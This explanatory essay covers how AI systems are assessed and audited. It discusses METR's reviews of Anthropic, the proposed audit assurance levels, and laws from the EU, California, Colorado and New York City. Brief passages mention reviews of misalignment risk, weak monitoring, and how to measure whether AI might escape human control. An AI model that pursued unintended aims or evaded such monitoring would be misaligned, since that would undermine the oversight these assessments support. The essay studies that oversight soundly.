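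Shading on the grid roughly indicates which goals each combination is likely to support. This could help a legislator notice when a rule doesn't suit its goal. For instance, a rule that lets companies explore their own systems however they like is a poor way to gather evidence for lawsuits. Bogen doesn't recommend any single position on the grid. She wants internal and external assessors to share their findings.

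The grid leaves out when an assessment happens and what it examines, which Bogen sets aside for clarity. Timing is closely tied to independence, because the most independent assessors can usually start only after release. If their work led to more repairs than internal testing did, a researcher couldn't use the grid to tell whether the reason was their independence or that they were studying harms that had already happened to real people. Bogen returns to timing in her recommendations, where she calls assessment before deployment critical but expects the most actionable insights to come from independent work in the setting where people use the system.

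What an assessment examines matters just as much. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole company. A test timed to a model's public release can also miss risks from its earlier use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed this kind of risk by examining AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of whole companies more promising than checks on single models at release. Both approaches could fall in the same place on Bogen's grid but reveal very different problems.

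### Access and independence at leading AI companies

Across Bogen's three levels, assessors tend to have less access the more independent they are. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, aims to give auditors both access and independence. Auditors with no commercial or political ties would use non-public information, such as training records and staff interviews, to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one.

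The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI. Auditors at the lower levels depend more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
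- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

For Bogen, confidence in an assessment depends mainly on the assessor's independence from the company. Brundage and colleagues also require independence, but in their scheme confidence rises as auditors see and verify more for themselves. They consider assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient. Their scheme is only a proposal, though, and some of them work at METR and other organisations that do this kind of auditing.

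METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how the combination works in practice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had non-public material and agreed with the conclusion, but it published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

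The October review concerned misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

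In this case, access gave the reviewers reasons for criticism that outsiders lacked, and they could publish it. This counts against any strict trade-off between access and independence. But the reviewers had little formal independence, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, they could publish freely only because Anthropic chose not to intervene, and the public might not learn about reviews that a company blocks.

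By then Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators joined under an arrangement that gives Anthropic no veto over their conclusions. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The table compares this study with the October review and with METR's (2026) September evaluation of the Claude Mythos 5.1 model.

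| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, plus a few tests by METR | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
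| November: AI research | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

When METR had greater access, it could show the public a smaller share of its evidence. Three cases at one company don't establish a trend, and the subject of the November study was probably the most commercially sensitive. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low and said that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

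Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters more as its access grows. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges believes the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

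METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, although outsiders cannot know whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Meta could not dismiss its reviewer's role without breaching a legal settlement, whereas METR's role at Anthropic began as a voluntary commitment by the company.

Even a fully independent reviewer would lack an agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. METR reports a similar difficulty in its November study of AI research. Much of the redacted evidence,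 it says, had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and readers could not have judged which team was right.

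## How findings should lead to action

A company can leave its product unchanged even after an assessor asks the right question, gets full access and publishes damning findings. Bogen ends *Assessing AI* with recommendations meant to make that less likely. They are roughly in sequence, from steps taken before any testing to a record of what the company fixed.

### From a stated goal to a documented fix

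Whoever proposes or requires an assessment should first state its goal. Others can then judge whether the method suits the goal and debate whether the goal is the right one. Bogen expects a general requirement to reveal problems without holding anyone accountable for them. A very narrow requirement may produce strong safeguards against one harm while reducing interest in looking for others.

For specific tests, the next step is to set the threshold of concern before testing. Bogen thinks such a test is useful mostly because of what happens when a result exceeds the threshold, such as further testing, a required fix or a finding that the risk is unacceptable. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of test conversations. If it agreed beforehand to delay the launch at any rate above 1%, it has already decided what to do. Without a limit, someone who wants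 to launch on time can argue that 2% is acceptable because the last model scored 3%.

She also wants people to revisit thresholds periodically, with input from affected communities. This only works if the reviews happen between tests, because a threshold doesn't constrain a company that can change it after seeing the result.

Assessors should then disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The version can be hard to identify because, as CDT explained in its 2025 comments to a working group advising California on AI policy, developers increasingly release frequent small updates. Each is too minor to get its own system card (the document that usually accompanies a new model and describes its testing), but several can add up to a considerably different model. CDT suggested that developers report at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

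In the same comments, CDT asked for enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat a developer's tests. A summary that rates a model's risk as "low" or "medium" doesn't allow that. CDT pointed to Epoch AI, a research organisation that ran a mathematics benchmark on OpenAI's o3-mini model and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own.

Bogen also proposes formal channels for passing findings between insiders and outsiders, so that a journalist's discovery reaches the engineers who can act on it. The company then has to fix the problem and document the fix.

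Bogen remarks that red-teaming "is not a mitigation unto itself". Red-teamers find out how a system fails. To make it fail less often, someone has to remove harmful data and retrain the model, pay people to label more examples for further training, or add a safety filter. A company that lists red-teaming among its safeguards is treating finding faults as if it were fixing them. Bogen applies the same reasoning to assessments in general, arguing that providers shouldn't be able to treat doing one as enough and that policymakers should give them reasons to act on the results.

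If a company faces penalties for failing to fix known problems, its safest course may be to look for fewer of them. Company lawyers who are already wary of written findings would have another reason to discourage them. A duty to act on findings therefore needs to come with a duty to look for problems, including a minimum standard for how thorough the search must be. Bogen's wording is also open to dispute, since she asks for "reasonable" mitigation "where warranted" and doesn't say who decides what is reasonable or warranted.

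### How laws attach consequences

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor's verdict is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must suggest improvements and a timeframe for making them. The company then has a month to set out what it will do or justify not following the suggestions.

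Bogen doubts that this will produce the right changes, because lawmakers did not define how platforms should deal with particular risks. An auditor who thinks a platform has done too little about election misinformation has no agreed standard to hold it to, and the platform can simply disagree. The European Commission has more power, since it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was not prompted by an audit. The Commission had opened the investigation two years earlier, before the first audit reports appeared.

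California's SB 1047 would have linked findings to consequences more directly, because test results could have triggered safeguards up to shutting a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

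A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives companies' promises some legal force, but it also lets each company write the standard it must meet. California is still working out the details, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

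State lawmakers returned to outside auditing in 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two California laws signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. Illinois had gone further in July by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that California's governor wanted action within 30 days on bills to put large AI developers under external supervision and let the state order shutdowns in an emergency, which put shutdown back on the agenda two years after the veto.

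Colorado went in the opposite direction. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess the risk of discrimination. Companies that followed the required steps would have had a "rebuttable presumption" that they had taken reasonable care, meaning that the state would have had to prove otherwise. Bogen inferred that the law's drafters expected impact assessments to reduce discrimination if companies conducted them properly. The presumption would have given companies a reason to conduct assessments, but it could also have protected companies whose assessments were perfunctory if regulators couldn't tell them from careful ones.

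Colorado replaced its original AI law before it took effect, so nobody will find out how it would have worked. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the change as a move from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT (2026), unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

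According to IAPP, a company will have to tell people in Colorado when it uses automated technology in a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain in plain language what part the technology played, and they can correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. So an applicant has a remedy if the system recorded their income wrongly. But discrimination often shows up only across thousands of decisions, and a person who has received one explanation can't tell from it whether a lender refuses people like them twice as often as others.

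The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023, a federal bill that never passed, came closest to the sequence Bogen recommends. It would have required companies to compare an automated system with the process it replaced, consult affected communities, and keep testing how the system performed for different groups. Companies would also have had to attempt to mitigate any "likely material negative impact", though the bill would not have required them to succeed. Bogen cites the bill as an example of giving companies more guidance on what to measure against.

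### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force for longer than most AI audit rules, and researchers have studied how employers responded to it. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

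For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audits. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The 95% of employers that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and one that decides it doesn't has no duty to post anything, including its reasons. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did. Outsiders can't tell where in that range the true rate falls, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

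In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators did not route three quarters of them correctly.

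Several things went wrong, and they need different remedies. One problem is the metric. An auditor must calculate the ratios, but the law sets no minimum and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly. Employers only have to post the ratios, whatever they are, so one whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies by posting a ratio of 0.5. The calculations also leave out age and disability, and in some circumstances an employer can rely on an audit that used other employers' data.

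A separate problem is that the city's rules apply only where a tool's output replaces human judgement or carries decisive weight, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and different colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

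The third failure is enforcement, which was weak in large part because it relied on complaints. A rejected candidate can't easily complain about software that the employer never mentioned. The Comptroller's figures suggest that more careful inspections would find many more potential violations, although the sample was small and some employers might show that they were exempt.

Better enforcement alone would only lead more employers to publish their impact ratios. Groves and her colleagues argue that the law's theory of change was wrong, because lawmakers relied on transparency and gave nobody the job of stopping biased tools. This seems right. Local Law 144 holds a promising position on Bogen's grid because it requires a specific measurement by an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or vendor, a rule she lists under high independence. But the law lacked the first and last steps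 in the sequence she recommends, which are setting a threshold in advance and requiring someone to fix what the auditor finds, so New York's experience supports those recommendations more than it supports the grid.

### What CDT has asked for

CDT applies the same ideas when it comments on government drafts. In early 2025 it commented on a NIST guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models, for instance in cyberattacks. It asked NIST to encourage developers to bring in independent experts when identifying who might misuse a model, designing tests, and assembling red teams. It argued that some of these experts should be social scientists, because testing what a model can do reveals little about who would misuse it and how. CDT also wanted independent evaluators to get access to models before release. It asked developers to monitor released models using methods that show them only anonymous,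 aggregated information about users' prompts.

Much of CDT's advice concerns documentation and draws on *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a 2024 report by Amy Winecoff and Bogen on how documents about AI systems can help people govern them. CDT told NIST to state the purpose of every document it recommends, since a record for a company's own engineers should look different from one for the public. CDT also wanted developers to consult a document's intended readers while writing it, because otherwise a company can produce a long document that a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool can't use.

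In its California comments, CDT warned of "transparency-washing", where companies make token disclosures that require little of them and hold nobody to account. Vague demands for openness make this easy and use up political will that could have supported better measures. CDT urged the working group to tie each disclosure to a regulatory objective and to add incentives, missing from the group's draft, for developers to let qualified third parties assess models before release. CDT, a civil-liberties organisation, also acknowledged a difficulty with its own proposals, which is that US laws compelling companies to disclose information may conflict with the First Amendment.

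By September 2026 the Lab had many audit proposals to respond to, which CDT sorted by design. Some would require audits for certain uses of AI, and others would develop a field of independent organisations to certify models against particular claims. Others called for a single testing body, government approval before release, or placing outsiders inside AI companies. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that insiders miss, but describes reliable evaluation as an unsolved technical problem.

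According to Broadband Breakfast's summary, the Lab's main worries in that paper are capture, where companies come to control the scrutiny they face, and "regulatory moats", rules that protect big companies by burdening smaller rivals. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, a model could pass every test for help with biological weapons and still steer Black home-buyers away from certain neighbourhoods.

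That September, Bogen said outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own, citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Both industries have had professional inspectors for decades, along with regulators who can act on the inspectors' reports, but AI auditors mostly lack such regulators.

### The case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, raised a more fundamental objection in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), which is that audits risk entrenching that power. It argued that because companies hold the data and the expertise, they end up shaping what counts as a good audit, then use the result to show that their products are acceptable. The work of proving harm falls on those with the fewest resources, such as advocacy groups and the people a system has hurt.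 The paper also argued that audits draw attention away from structural measures and from the question of whether anyone should build or sell a particular system at all.

Local Law 144 illustrates the point about burdens, because employers decided whether the law covered them and the city waited for rejected job-seekers to complain. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, is weaker evidence of capture than AI Now's supporters might suggest. A company might support a rule because it expects to control the auditors, wants its rivals held to the same standard, or thinks the rule is sensible.

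In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues classified audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, civil society groups and consultants, then examined their results. Only some had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The researchers connected success to an audit's design and methods, and to the institutions around it. This criticism is less sweeping than AI Now's, because it implies that people could learn from the audits that worked.

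Both kinds of criticism were available when Bogen wrote *Assessing AI*. She cites Birhane's paper repeatedly and concedes much of the argument. She wants public money for independent assessors and technical infrastructure, and pay for affected people who take part. She also wants a mix of research, assurance, mitigation and enforcement, because no single kind of assessment can achieve every goal. Public funding would answer part of AI Now's complaint about burdens, if governments provided it. Her goals for assessment also include keeping systems off the market and withdrawing those that exceed a limit, so assessment need not end in approval.

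Her answer to the claim that audits crowd out stronger measures is weaker. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows what legislators would have passed instead of audits. One example that doesn't support AI Now's claim is Colorado, which replaced its mandatory impact assessments with notices, explanations and a right to correct data.
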